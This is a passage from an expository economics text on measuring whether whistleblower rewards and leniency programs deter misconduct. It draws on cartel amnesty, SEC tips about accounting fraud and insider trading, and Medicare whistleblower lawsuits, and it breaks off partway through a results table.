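But an agency with a random sample can measure what the tips miss. Suppose a health agency audits 1,000 of its 50,000 clinics at random and finds that 80 overbill, 4 of which had been named in earlier tips. The chance that a violation leads to a tip is therefore about 5 percent. About 4,000 of the 50,000 clinics overbill, and tips have named about 200 of them. The agency now has estimates of V and p in the identity R = V × p. It should keep the tips from the auditors until they have finished, because an auditor who knows about a tip will probably search that clinic harder.

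The comparison can also show how much the audits miss. Suppose tips about the same 1,000 clinics later lead investigators to confirm overbilling at five of them, and the random audits had caught four of the five. The audits then seem to find about 80 percent of violations, so the true number among the 1,000 clinics is closer to 100 than to the 80 the audits found. This assumes that the violations employees report are as easy to audit as the rest. An employee may know about forged records that would fool any auditor, which is a reason to treat 100 as a minimum.

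Four matches among 80 violators are too few for a precise estimate, and the true chance of a tip could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percent. If rewards doubled that chance from 5 to 10 percent, the agency would need about 430 violators in its sample before the rewards and another 430 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. At 8 violators per 100 clinics, that means roughly 5,400 random audits each time, more than the IRS now plans to do in a year for individual tax returns nationwide.

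## Price-fixing cartels: telling deterrence from detection after an amnesty program changed

A tax agency can audit returns at random, but it would be difficult to sample industries at random for price-fixing, as Harrington and Chang (2009) point out in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*. Customers are little help because they often don't know that sellers have fixed the price. Competition authorities have instead given cartel members a reason to turn themselves in.

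### Amnesty for the first to confess

A leniency program waives some or all of the punishment for the first cartel member to confess. The firm acts as the whistleblower, and its reward is a reduced fine or no fine.

Suppose two firms fix prices and each would owe $50 million if convicted. If both stay silent and have a 10 percent chance of getting caught, each faces an expected fine of $5 million. But if one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays $50 million. Each firm therefore has a strong reason to confess as soon as it suspects the other might.

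The US Justice Department announced its current approach on August 10, 1993. A company could avoid criminal prosecution by confessing, cooperating fully and meeting some other conditions, and executives who came forward with it could seek leniency too. The department's *Leniency Policy for Individuals* later made a similar offer to people who approach it on their own behalf. This is close to an ordinary whistleblower program, except that these people took part in the crime. According to Emons (2020), the 1993 revision committed the department to leniency for the first confessor and allowed amnesty even after an investigation had begun.

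Leniency could also help cartels, because it lowers the fines that some members pay. Harrington and Chang's model shows how the effects compete. Take a two-firm cartel with a 10 percent chance of collapsing in any year and a 10 percent chance of conviction whether or not it collapses. Without leniency, each firm expects to pay 10 percent of the full fine. With leniency, both firms rush to confess when the cartel collapses, so the chance of conviction rises to 19 percent. Only one of them pays in that case, which works out at half the fine each on average:

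(0.09 × full fine) + (0.10 × half the fine) = 14 percent of the full fine

So leniency makes this cartel less attractive. But if the authority already had a 60 percent chance of convicting it, leniency would lower the expected fine slightly, from 60 to 59 percent of the full fine. Real authorities probably catch far fewer cartels than that.

Emons credits the 1993 revision with substantially increasing the number of cartels detected. But a count of cases doesn't show whether the revision deterred anyone.

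### The jump and the fall

In Miller's test, better detection shows up as a jump in cartel discoveries, and deterrence as a later fall below the level before the program changed. The fall can take several years to appear.

For example, suppose 100 cartels are running. Each year the authority catches 10 percent of them, another 10 percent collapse unnoticed, and 20 new ones form, so the total stays at 100 and the authority catches 10 a year. A new program then doubles the detection rate to 20 percent. The table compares what happens next if 20 new cartels still form each year with what happens if fear that a member will confess cuts that number to 10.

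| Year of the program | Cartels running, no deterrence | Caught | Cartels running, with deterrence | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 80 | 16 |
| 3 | 83 | 17 | 66 | 13 |
| 4 | 78 | 16 | 56 | 11 |
| 5 | 75 | 15 | 49 | 10 |
| 6 | 72 | 14 | 45 | 9 |
| Long run | 67 | 13 | 33 | 7 |

Discoveries double in the first year in both versions. Without deterrence, they settle at 13 a year, above the old level, because the authority now catches some cartels that would have collapsed unnoticed. With deterrence, they fall below the old level in about the fifth year. An observer with only the first three years of counts could not tell the two versions apart with any confidence.

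The test can also miss modest deterrence. If the number of new cartels fell from 20 to 16 a year, the number running would drop from 100 to 53, but discoveries would stay above their old level, settling at about 11 a year. Harrington and Chang prove more generally that, in their model, a higher detection rate always reduces the number of cartels but can raise or lower the number discovered.

Miller's data include both indictments and informations (criminal charges that prosecutors file without a grand jury). *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi 2011) describes Miller's model, in which each industry is either competing or colluding. Industries move between these states according to three probabilities: that competing firms start to collude, that the authority discovers a cartel, and that a cartel ends by itself. Together these predict how the number of discoveries changes over time after a new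 policy. Miller could then look for the combination of shifts in these probabilities that best fit the actual record from 1985 to 2005.

Miller also ran a simpler test using a Poisson regression, a statistical method for counts, to check whether discoveries rose immediately after the 1993 revision and later fell below their pre-revision level. Ormosi writes in a working paper that Miller found no effect on deterrence, but this contradicts Miller's abstract, which reports results consistent with both increased detection and increased deterrence.

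### Other reasons for discoveries to fall

Miller's interpretation needs two identifying assumptions. One is that the higher detection rate lasted. In the table's version without deterrence, 72 cartels are operating in year six. If the program's novelty had worn off and the detection rate had fallen back to 10 percent, the authority would have caught only 7 that year, below the old level of 10, even though new cartels kept forming at the same pace. Discoveries would then climb back toward 10 as the population recovered, so a long enough record could reveal the mistake of reading the drop as deterrence.

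The other assumption, that nothing else discouraged cartels in the same years, is harder to defend. Federal sentencing guidelines had allowed much higher fines since 1991. The department shifted its enforcement strategy toward international cartels in the mid-1990s, according to Griffin's *A Summary Overview of the Antitrust Division's Criminal Enforcement Program* (2003). In 2004, Congress raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million and the maximum prison term to 10 years.

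The 2004 law came too late to explain much in data that end in 2005. The higher fines of 1991 are a more serious alternative explanation. In Harrington and Chang's model, raising penalties reduces both the number of cartels and the number discovered, without an initial jump in discoveries. So if leniency had improved only detection and all the deterrence had come from the higher fines, discoveries would still have jumped after 1993 and then fallen below their old level. The jump in Miller's data is therefore better evidence about leniency than the later fall.

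The 1993 revision applied to price-fixers everywhere in the United States at once, so it left no uncovered industries to serve as a comparison group. Berger and Lee describe the same difficulty with the SEC's rewards.

### Which cartels die first

Harrington and Chang suggest looking at how long discovered cartels had lasted as well as how many there were. Their model has many industries, which differ in how much a firm can gain by secretly undercutting the others. Where the gain is large, a burst of high demand makes cheating too tempting and the cartel breaks up, usually while it is still young. Cartels can last for years in industries where the gain is small.

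When an authority becomes more effective, fragile cartels become unprofitable first and collapse at once. The authority can't discover cartels that no longer exist, so a growing share of those it finds are sturdier ones. An effective policy should therefore raise the average duration of discovered cartels in the short run.

Imagine 50 fragile cartels that last 2 years on average and 50 sturdy ones that last 8. If the authority is equally likely to find any of them, the average discovered cartel is 5 years old. A tougher policy then destroys 40 of the fragile ones. The average among the remaining 60 is 7 years:

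(10 × 2 + 50 × 8) ÷ 60 = 7

Later the average duration should fall again because the authority also catches sturdy cartels sooner. If sturdy cartels now last 6 years instead of 8, the average falls to 5.3 years. For leniency programs, Harrington and Chang's simulations show that the long-run average can end up higher or lower than it was at the start, so only the short-run rise is informative.

If cartel durations fall in the first years after a new policy, its supporters should worry, since the fall may mean that more fragile cartels are surviving. Many people would read it as a success instead. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, for example, suggests that increasingly short durations may be a sign that enforcement is working. Harrington and Chang would agree that tougher enforcement shortens the lives of the cartels that still form, but they expect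 this effect to come later.

The prediction depends on the least profitable cartels also being the shortest-lived. Harrington and Chang constructed a case where that fails, in which the least competitive industries also have the steadiest profits. Firms there gain little from colluding, but their cartels last because profits are steady. A tougher policy therefore destroys long-lived cartels, and average duration falls. They think such cases are uncommon. The signal also weakens if each industry's profits change little from year to year, because cartels then rarely collapse by themselves. The result for ordinary detection is proved, but the result for leniency comes from simulations with particular parameter values.

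Leniency may also affect measured cartel duration. Investigators who raid an office can date a cartel only as far back as the surviving documents go, but a confessing firm can tell them about earlier years. Average measured duration would then rise after a leniency program began, as the theory predicts for a policy that works, even if no cartel had collapsed.

In real data, the effect of an amnesty program is hard to separate from that of other policies introduced around the same time. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of contemporary international cartels, found that cartels became significantly more likely to end for any reason after 1995. That was two years after the US revised its amnesty program, but it was also when competition authorities expanded their enforcement against international cartels.

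Discovered cartels may also have lasted longer or shorter than hidden ones. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, Harrington and Wei modeled how cartels form, end and come to light to put bounds on the resulting bias. Finland offered a rare chance to avoid this bias because cartels there were typically legal and had to be registered until 1990. Ormosi notes that researchers used Harrington and Chang's framework to estimate how often Finnish industries were in a cartel between 1951 and 1990. But legal cartels had no reason to fear that a member would confess, so the Finnish results can't show how leniency works.

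### Counting what two sources both find

Ecologists use a different method, capture-recapture, to estimate the size of a population they can't see. They trap some animals, mark them, release them and set the traps again. The share of marked animals in the second catch is an estimate of the share of the population caught the first time.

Applied to cartels, suppose one source, such as confessions, reveals 40 cases and another, such as complaints from customers, reveals 30. Twelve cases appear in both. The first source has therefore found 12 of the second source's 30, or 40 percent. If it found 40 percent of all cartels, its 40 cases imply that about 100 exist:

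40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two sources together have found 58 different cartels (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain hidden.

The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a cartel in one is no more or less likely to appear in the other. This fails if some cartels are simply easier to find. Suppose there really are 100 cartels, but 50 of them have so many members and such careless managers that they are easy to catch, while neither source ever finds the other 50. The first source still finds 40 cases and the second 30. Since the first has found 80 percent of the easy cartels, 24 of the second source's cases now overlap:

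40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The estimate is half the true number and leaves out every hard case. It would also look precise, because a large overlap makes the margin of error small.

Dependence can also produce the opposite error. If officials drop a customer's complaint whenever a confession has already covered the same cartel, the overlap might be only 6 cases. The formula would then give 200.

Because authorities can't use random audits as one of the sources for price-fixing, the estimate depends entirely on the overlap between two imperfect ones.

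### Repeat offenders in Europe

Ormosi applied the capture-recapture method to European Commission cartel cases, treating firms as the animals and each year from 1985 to 2005 as one round of trapping. A firm is marked when the Commission exposes its part in a cartel, and it may be caught again if it is still colluding later. The data cover 110 cases and 492 firms, 94 of them repeat offenders.

The population changes over time, so he needed two probabilities: the chance of capture in a given year, *p*, and the chance that a firm remains catchable into the next year, *s*. A firm stops being catchable if it goes out of business, gives up price-fixing or learns to hide perfectly. Take a firm that the Commission caught in year one, missed in year two, caught in year three and missed in year four. The probability of the events after the first capture is:

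s × (1 − p) × s × p × [(1 − s) + s × (1 − p)]

The bracket covers the two possible reasons for missing the firm in year four, either that it was no longer catchable or that it was catchable and escaped. With *s* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2, the whole expression is about 0.086. Ormosi's software tried different values of *s* and *p* until it found those that made the actual histories of all 492 firms most likely.

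In his best-fitting model, the yearly chance of capture was under 20 percent in all but three years and often under 10 percent, with peaks around 1993 and 1998. Only 29 percent of firms (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 41 percent) remained catchable into the year right after a capture, compared with 88 percent in later years. Many firms seem to drop out after one conviction, while the rest keep offending. But firms that stopped fixing prices look the same in the data as firms that became better at hiding it, so the 29 percent is only weak evidence of specific deterrence.

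Ormosi treats his capture rates as upper bounds. They describe only firms that the Commission caught at least once, and firms it has never caught are probably harder to catch. A large company may also have several divisions in different cartels, and the chance of catching at least one division is higher than the chance of catching any particular one.

The estimate would not be an upper bound if convicted firms learned to hide better without becoming impossible to catch, and so had a lower chance of later capture than firms the Commission has never caught. Ormosi allowed the share of firms that remained catchable to differ after a capture. He also tested models in which the chance of capture itself differed. These models fit the data less well, but 94 repeat offenders may be too few to settle the question.

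The firms aren't independent either, because one raid exposes every member of a cartel and sometimes several cartels. Ormosi found more variation in the data than independent firms would produce, judged the excess tolerable, and widened his margins of error to allow for it. The wider margins account for having less information than 492 independent firms would provide, but they don't correct any bias in the estimate.

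The published version, *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi 2014), used a larger set of 588 firms that the Commission had caught by 2009. It also found a discovery rate of less than one in five.

### A yearly rate is not a lifetime rate

Earlier estimates relied on how long cartels lasted. If every cartel has the same chance of ending each year, shorter recorded durations imply a higher chance. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) applied this method to US cases, and Ormosi reports the result that *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) obtained with it for Europe.

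| Study | Where and when | Evidence | Chance of getting caught in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | United States, 1961–1988 | Durations | At most 13–17% |
| Combe and colleagues | European Union, 1969–2007 | Durations | 12.9–13.3% |
| Ormosi | European Union, 1985–2005 | Repeat captures | Mostly under 20%, often under 10% |

The agreement is encouraging, but all three studies use data only from cartels that someone caught, so their methods would miss any group of cartels that leaves no evidence and never confesses. Older surveys of antitrust lawyers gave less precise estimates, putting the detection rate below 50 percent.

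These yearly rates are easily mistaken for the share of cartels that are ever caught. Ormosi himself writes that "less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered", although his model estimates the chance of capture in a single year. A cartel with a 15 percent chance of being caught each year has a 62 percent chance of being caught within six years (1 − 0.85⁶), and the usual rule of thumb is that cartels last five to eight years on average. The 62 percent is only as reliable as the yearly figure, and it is an upper bound if that figure is. An evaluator who used 15 percent as the lifetime rate would conclude that almost six cartels escape for every one caught, when the same evidence is consistent with fewer than one.

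Ormosi also estimated deterrence by using his yearly capture rates as p in the identity R = V × p. If cases rise from 10 to 15 while the chance of capture rises from 10 to 20 percent, the number of active cartels must have fallen from 100 to 75. By this reasoning, he found a large gain in deterrence around 1996, when the Commission introduced its own leniency program.

This estimate is fragile because the chance of capture, *p*, is estimated from repeat offenders. If leniency made convicted firms easier to catch but had little effect on other firms, the estimate of *p* would rise too much and the formula would show deterrence that never happened. The Commission also set up a special cartel unit in 1998, near the second peak in captures. Ormosi acknowledges that his data end too soon to show whether the number of cases eventually fell below its level before 1996, as Miller's test would require.

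Davies and Ormosi later used simulations to estimate the harm from cartels rather than their number. By their cautious estimates, the harm from detected cartels is at most a sixth of the total that would occur without enforcement, and deterrence removes at least twice as much harm as detection does. If they are right, most of the benefit of cartel enforcement does not appear in case records.

### When confessions dry up

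A fall in leniency applications, like a fall in tips, could mean fewer cartels or less trust in the program.

Confessions may fall even if price-fixing continues. A firm that confesses escapes the criminal fine but can still be sued by its customers. The Department of Justice explained that the 2004 law encouraged confessions by limiting the damages that a cooperating applicant must pay. Competition Policy International (2019), in an issue on leniency, raised a newer worry that cartels may stop leaving written proof of intent. A firm without such proof has less to offer in exchange for amnesty and less to fear from a partner's confession.

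In *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes*, written for the OECD, Lapenta (2023) advises authorities not to rely too heavily on leniency and to use a range of other detection tools. Following this advice would also improve measurement. Suppose an authority screens bidding data for signs of collusion with the same effort every year and finds 10 cartels annually. If leniency applications halve because cartels have become rarer, screening should soon find about 5 a year. If it still finds 10, it is more likely that firms have become less willing to confess.

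## Rewards for securities tips: did accounting fraud fall?

Like the cartel amnesty of 1993, the SEC's reward program applied to the whole country at once when it began in August 2011, so it left no comparison group of companies. The years before it are also a poor baseline because they include the financial crisis.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies where state laws already let employees earn money by reporting accounting fraud with companies whose employees had never had that opportunity. They expected the SEC program to change little in the first group and more in the second. They estimated that it reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud in the second group by 12 to 22 percent relative to the first.

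### Exposure through pension funds

The federal False Claims Act is little use against accounting fraud, because a company that misleads its shareholders does not directly harm the federal government. It can harm state governments, whose pension funds own shares. Some states have false claims laws broad enough to reward people who expose this kind of fraud. Berger and Lee count 17 such states, plus the District of Columbia, in 2010. Another 11 states had laws that covered only Medicaid fraud, and 22 had none.

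A company's exposure depends on who owns its shares, not on where it is located. Ohio had no false claims law, but an Ohio manufacturer became exposed to California's law once a California state pension fund bought its stock.

In *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?*, the dissertation that preceded the article, Lee (2017) used SEC filings to identify the shares the state funds held. Her test of the SEC program included 882 companies exposed to a broad state law between 2008 and 2010, and 223 that were not. The published study covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*.

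The method is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change at newly exposed companies − change at already exposed companies

Suppose the average fraud score of the newly exposed companies falls from 1.00 to 0.78 after 2011, while the score of the already exposed companies falls from 1.00 to 0.95. The economic recovery might explain the fall of 0.05 that both groups share. The remaining 0.17 is the estimated effect of the SEC program. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the program. If the already exposed companies also reacted to it, the subtraction removes part of the program's effect, and the estimate is too low.

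Berger and Lee estimated the effect of the state laws separately. The probability of fraud, as measured by the score, fell by 11.5 percent after companies became exposed to a broad state law. The effect was larger where the law offered whistleblowers more money.

Both estimates are larger in the published article than in the dissertation, where the state laws and the SEC program each reduced the score by about 7 percent. In the dissertation, Lee also found that audit fees fell by 4 to 5 percent, which she took as a sign that auditors saw less risk. The published article finds no effect of the SEC program on audit fees, so its larger estimate of the program's effect on the score lacks that support.

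### Whether managers knew

The comparison only works if the state laws put pressure on managers before 2011. If managers never noticed the laws, companies already exposed to them had no reason to react less to the SEC's offer, and the gap between the groups must have another cause.

Lee accepts that managers may not have known the rules. The state lawsuits she cites as examples were against a bank, Bank of New York Mellon, and she infers that other kinds of company could face similar suits. She also tested whether the effect was larger at companies where the pension funds held bigger stakes, since managers there were more likely to be aware of the funds, and found that it was not. Lee concludes that exposure matters rather than the size of the stake, but the effect would also not have varied with stake size if managers had paid no attention to pension funds.

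The link between the effect and the size of the rewards is better evidence that managers knew about the law, because managers who had never heard of it would not have responded to how much it paid. The timing also fits, since in Lee's data the exposed and unexposed companies moved in parallel before exposure and diverged over the following two to three years.

She also ran a placebo test with the state laws that cover only Medicaid fraud, which should have had no effect because her sample excluded health care companies. The estimate was about half the size of the main one and not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the test had only 372 companies, against 3,164 in the main analysis, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The equivalent placebo for the SEC program was more convincing because the estimate was slightly positive and differed significantly from the main result.

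### A score in place of a count

Because better detection and deterrence can cancel out in a count of detected frauds, Berger and Lee used the F-score instead, a measure that the accounting researcher Patricia Dechow and three colleagues published in 2011. Dechow's team studied companies that the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts, and estimated how strongly various accounting items predicted such a case:

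F-score = predicted chance of a misstatement ÷ average chance of a misstatement

The average chance was 0.37 percent, so a company with a score of 2 has a predicted chance of 0.74 percent. Companies' scores averaged 1.9 in the years when they misstated their accounts and returned to about 1 afterward.

Lee breaks down the effect of the state laws on the score by item. Each item's contribution to the fall is its change multiplied by its weight.

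| Item | Weight | Change after exposure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals (profit not yet matched by cash) | 0.790 | −0.009 | −0.007 |
| Growth in receivables (money customers owe) | 2.518 | −0.013 | −0.033 |
| Growth in inventory | 1.191 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Soft assets (neither cash nor property and equipment) | 1.979 | −0.014 | −0.028 |
| Growth in cash sales | 0.171 | −0.037 | −0.006 |
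| Change in return on assets | −0.932 | −0.006 | +0.006 |
| Issuing shares or debt | 1.029 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

Receivables and soft assets account for about 80 percent of the total. One would expect fraud to show up in receivables, because a company that books a fake sale must also record a customer who owes the money. But a company also lowers its score by collecting its bills faster or holding more of its assets in cash. Lee checked whether exposed companies had simply become more cautious and stopped growing, and found no evidence of slower growth.

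A deeper limitation is that Dechow's team built the score from frauds that the SEC had caught. Lee argues that this doesn't affect the direction of the result, because if the score measures the probability of detected fraud, V × p, and whistleblowers have raised p, then a fall in the score must mean a fall in V. This would hold if the score counted frauds detected after 2011, but its weights come from older cases and don't change with the number of tips the SEC receives. A lower score means only that a company looks less like those the SEC caught in the past. The company may have stopped cheating, or it may be cheating in a way that the SEC rarely caught.

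### A fall too large to be fraud alone

Fraud scores are also poor at identifying individual offenders. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst compared seven prediction models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false positives for each true one. The main reason, according to a 2020 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is that the SEC identifies fraud so rarely. Suppose 37 of 10,000 companies have a known misstatement. A model that flags 70 percent of them and 30 percent of the rest produces 26 correct warnings and 2,989 counted as false. Some of the 2,989 may be undetected frauds, so the model's true record is probably better than it looks.

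Errors about individual companies don't necessarily bias a comparison of averages. If the score is wrong about honest companies by the same amount before and after 2011, the error cancels. But honest companies make up most of the average, and a reward program may change their accounting too.

A rough calculation suggests that the drop in scores Berger and Lee estimate is too large to come only from companies that stopped committing fraud. Suppose 11.2 percent of companies are committing fraud, the prevalence that Berger and Lee take from a draft of the Andersen study. If these companies score 1.9 and all others score 1, the average is 1.10. If every fraud stopped, the average would fall to 1, a drop of 9 percent, which is below Berger and Lee's range. To produce a drop of 17 percent, the middle of the range, the fraudulent companies would need an average score of about 2.8, and all of them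 would have to stop.

Much of the fall more likely came from companies that were not committing fraud, or at least not the kind the Andersen study counted. Lee notes that the score also rises with aggressive accounting that stays within the rules. It is typically high in the three years before a misstatement, when managers are still using legal flexibility. A manager who worries about a report to the SEC may become more careful with all of these choices. That would be a benefit, and some of the aggressive accounting might have turned into fraud later, but a 17 percent fall in the score does not mean 17 percent fewer frauds.

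Berger and Lee treat the two as the same when they put their result in context. They multiply 17 percent by the prevalence of 11.2 percent and conclude that 1.9 percent of large public companies avoided fraud, which saved 0.29 percent of the stock market's value each year.

This calculation also applies the estimate to every large company, although the estimate describes only the newly exposed ones, which were about a fifth of Lee's sample. If the other four fifths did not react to the SEC program, the overall reduction is about 3.4 percent, and the share of companies that avoided fraud is closer to 0.4 percent. State laws may have been deterring fraud at those other companies, but that would not be an effect of the SEC program. If those companies did react to the program, the true share is above 0.4 percent.

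### Aggressive reporting

Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found a significant fall in the likelihood of financial reporting fraud at US companies. Their early results, which they summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, concern abnormal accruals, the part of a company's accruals that its cash flows, revenue and equipment don't predict. These can be a sign that managers are booking revenue early, or overstating expenses in a good year to report a better profit in a bad one. In data from 2006 to 2014, abnormal accruals were about 11 percent lower after the program began.

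That fall alone could reflect the end of the crisis, because the prediction is likely to fit badly when a company's sales are swinging. Wiedman and Zhu therefore compared the change across groups of companies. Abnormal accruals did not fall significantly at health care companies, which had long faced whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act. Abnormal accruals fell more at US companies than at Canadian ones. Among 224 companies with ratings of their internal reporting systems, the fall was larger at those with poor systems.

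The first two comparisons are open to the same objection about the crisis. Demand for health care tends to hold up in a recession, and Canada's banks came through 2008 in better shape than America's, so both groups may have had less to recover from. The third comparison is harder to attribute to the crisis. Employees who can't get their concerns heard inside their company have more reason to go to the SEC, so managers of such companies had more to fear from the program.

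The published study adds controls for the Dodd-Frank Act's other regulatory changes and for economic trends. It attributes the improvement to better internal whistleblower programs and more capable members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts.

Early research found that companies disclosed fewer weaknesses in their internal controls after 2011. Wiedman and Zhu read this as improvement, but managers may have become less willing to admit weaknesses, which would also reduce disclosures.

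### Insider trades

The agreement between these studies would be stronger evidence if they did not both rely on companies' accounts. *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (Raleigh, 2023, *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*) instead examines the profits top executives make when they buy shares in their own company, which they must report. If they buy because they know good news is coming, their purchases should be unusually profitable, so a fall in profits suggests that they are using less private information.

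Raleigh's sample was 19,999 purchases between 2007 and 2014, according to his summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He had no untreated group either, so he compared companies by how much the program threatened them. He used three signs to identify the most affected companies: they had lobbied against the rewards, they had weak internal whistleblower systems, or their share price had risen when the program passed, which suggests that investors thought they needed more oversight.

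In his dissertation, Raleigh (2020) measured executives' profits over the 180 days after each purchase, adjusted for general market movements. After Dodd-Frank, the profits of executives at companies that had lobbied fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points a day relative to those of other executives. That adds up to 7 to 11 points over the whole window, depending on whether the 180 days include weekends and holidays. The fall was 0.03 points a day at companies with weak internal systems and 0.06 at those whose share price had risen.

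Among the companies that had lobbied, only those with weak internal systems had a significant fall, of about 0.08 points a day, which supports the idea that the threat of a report was the cause. Executives also became less likely to sell shares before bad news. This is a more useful measure than profits on ordinary sales, because people often sell for innocent reasons, such as buying a house.

Raleigh's measure also misses some insider trading, because he could see only the trades that executives reported. The hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, whom the SEC fined more than $92 million with a whistleblower's help, traded on information that company insiders passed to him. An executive who stopped buying shares and started tipping off a friend would look deterred in Raleigh's data.

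### Other changes around 2011

Each of these comparisons removes the changes that affected both groups equally. The financial recovery and the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act bias the comparisons only if they affected the groups differently, which is quite possible.

In Berger and Lee's study, the newly exposed companies are those whose shares no pension fund from a state with a broad law had bought. They are probably smaller on average. If small suppliers had trouble getting paid in 2009 while large companies did not, the suppliers' receivables would have grown during the crisis and shrunk afterward. Their fraud scores would then have fallen relative to those of large companies, and the difference would look like deterrence. The researchers can adjust for size, but small companies may also differ in ways that the adjustments miss.

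Raleigh's comparison has a similar weakness. *Profits to opportunistic insider trading before and after the Dodd-Frank act* (2022) points out that the Act both created the rewards and expanded the legal prohibitions on insider trading. Companies with poor oversight might have reacted more strongly to any tightening of the rules.

The best answer to the objection is the separate test of the state laws. Lee's version covers 2001 to 2010, so neither the SEC program nor the later recovery can explain the result. Companies also became exposed to the laws in different years. More than a third became exposed in 2004, two years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but leaving out the companies first exposed in any one year hardly changed the estimate.

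Most of these companies became exposed to a state law because a pension fund bought their shares, and funds may prefer growing companies whose high scores would have fallen anyway. Lee therefore looked separately at companies the funds already owned when a state passed its law, and their scores fell slightly more, by about 9 percent. This is good evidence that the state laws had an effect, but it supports the SEC estimate only if the two kinds of reward work in much the same way.

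### Where the misconduct may have gone

The main contrary evidence concerns foreign companies. Lin, Song and Wang (2025), in *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor*, compared foreign companies registered with the SEC, which were subject to the program, with unregistered foreign companies. Both groups had US operations. After the program began, the registered companies cut the number of US accountants they employed by 7.0 percent more than the unregistered companies did.

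The companies did not significantly cut other US staff, and their US sales did not change significantly, so they were not simply leaving the country. They hired fewer new accountants in the United States but kept the senior ones, who would have been the riskiest to dismiss. They also hired more accountants abroad. The shift was stronger at companies with more exposure to corruption and at those from countries whose regulators cooperate less with US authorities.

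Lin and colleagues also found that the quality of these companies' financial reporting fell, though they call this evidence suggestive. One of their measures was the F-score, which improved at US companies in Berger and Lee's study. If that improvement is evidence of deterrence in the United States, the F-score result here should be taken seriously too. Lin and colleagues see no contradiction, because US companies have to keep most of their accounting in the country and tend to start with better governance. If they are right, the program improved financial reporting at companies that could not easily move potential whistleblowers out of its reach and worsened it at some that could.

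US companies may also avoid reports by telling their employees less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which companies do this when rewards are very high, making whistleblowing less likely because fewer people know enough to report anything.

Companies can also change the kind of fraud they commit. The version of the F-score that Lee used excludes off-balance-sheet items, so a company that hid its debts in a separate partnership might keep a normal score. She reports that versions including those items led to the same conclusion, which is some evidence against that particular shift. Neither kind of score would reveal a company that, like Sotheby's, kept accurate books and concealed a price-fixing agreement.

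The SEC's cases may give companies a reason to move in that direction. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi found that sanctions under the program were concentrated in a few types of violation, and suggested that the program may steer enforcers away from others. If managers notice this pattern, they should be less afraid of committing violations that rarely lead to an award.

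## Medicare billing: measuring the fraud that stopped after whistleblower lawsuits

Berger and Lee had to infer accounting fraud from a score, but Medicare researchers can look at the payments themselves because Medicare's records include every claim. When a whistleblower sues over a particular kind of billing, researchers can see how much Medicare paid for it each month before and after the suit.

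Leder-Luis's 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* used Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016. The data included every traditional Medicare claim for hospitals, nursing homes, hospices, home care and medical equipment, and a fifth of the claims for visits to doctors' offices. Claims contain only what providers billed, so the study could cover only frauds that change the bills.

### What a lawsuit prevents

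Leder-Luis estimates specific deterrence, the fall in the kind of misconduct that a particular case exposed, among everyone who practised it. In dollars:

specific deterrence = spending without the lawsuit − spending with the lawsuit

added up over the months after the suit. Suppose Medicare pays $10 million a year for a treatment that patients don't need. A whistleblower sues after three years, and payments fall to $2 million a year. The damages, which determine the settlement, are $30 million. Specific deterrence over the next five years is $40 million, before any discounting. If doctors had been about to abandon the treatment anyway, the damages would still be $30 million, but specific deterrence would be close to zero.

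The definition leaves out general deterrence, the reduction in other kinds of misconduct caused by a higher chance of enforcement. Leder-Luis assumes this effect is above zero but does not try to measure it.

Medicare's records contain the spending with the lawsuit. The spending without it never happened, so he had to estimate it.

### Building the missing record

A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated groups, with weights chosen to closely match the treated group before the event. Here the treated group is usually the suspect kind of billing, and the controls are other kinds of Medicare spending that no whistleblower suit had affected.

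Suspect billing often grows unusually fast, and few other kinds of care grow as fast in the same years. Leder-Luis therefore allows controls from different years, a method he calls staggered synthetic controls.

1. He collects other kinds of spending that saw a similar rise at some point.
2. He slides each one forward or backward in time until it best matches the suspect billing before the suit.
3. He chooses weights for the shifted controls so that their average matches the suspect billing as closely as possible before the suit.
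4. He adds up the gap between this average and actual spending over the five years after the suit, discounting later savings by 10 percent a year.
5. If providers switched to a substitute treatment, he subtracts the extra spending on it.

Suppose the suspect billing was $10 million, $20 million and $30 million in the three years before a 2005 suit. Control A was $8 million, $18 million and $28 million in 1999–2001, so its figures are moved forward three years. Control B was $12 million, $22 million and $32 million in 2002–2004 and needs no shift. With equal weights, the two controls match the suspect billing exactly. Control A then rose to $34 million in 2002 and control B to $46 million in 2005, an average of $40 million. If the suspect billing was $15 million in 2005, the estimated saving for that year is $25 million.

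The identifying assumption is that the suspect billing would have kept following the controls if nobody had sued.

### The four cases

Leder-Luis grouped suits with similar allegations and studied the four largest groups he could trace in Medicare claims. Together, these suits involved hundreds of health care providers.

| Case | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years | Saving per dollar of settlement |
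|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier payments to hospitals | $923 million | $17,460 million | $18.92 |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
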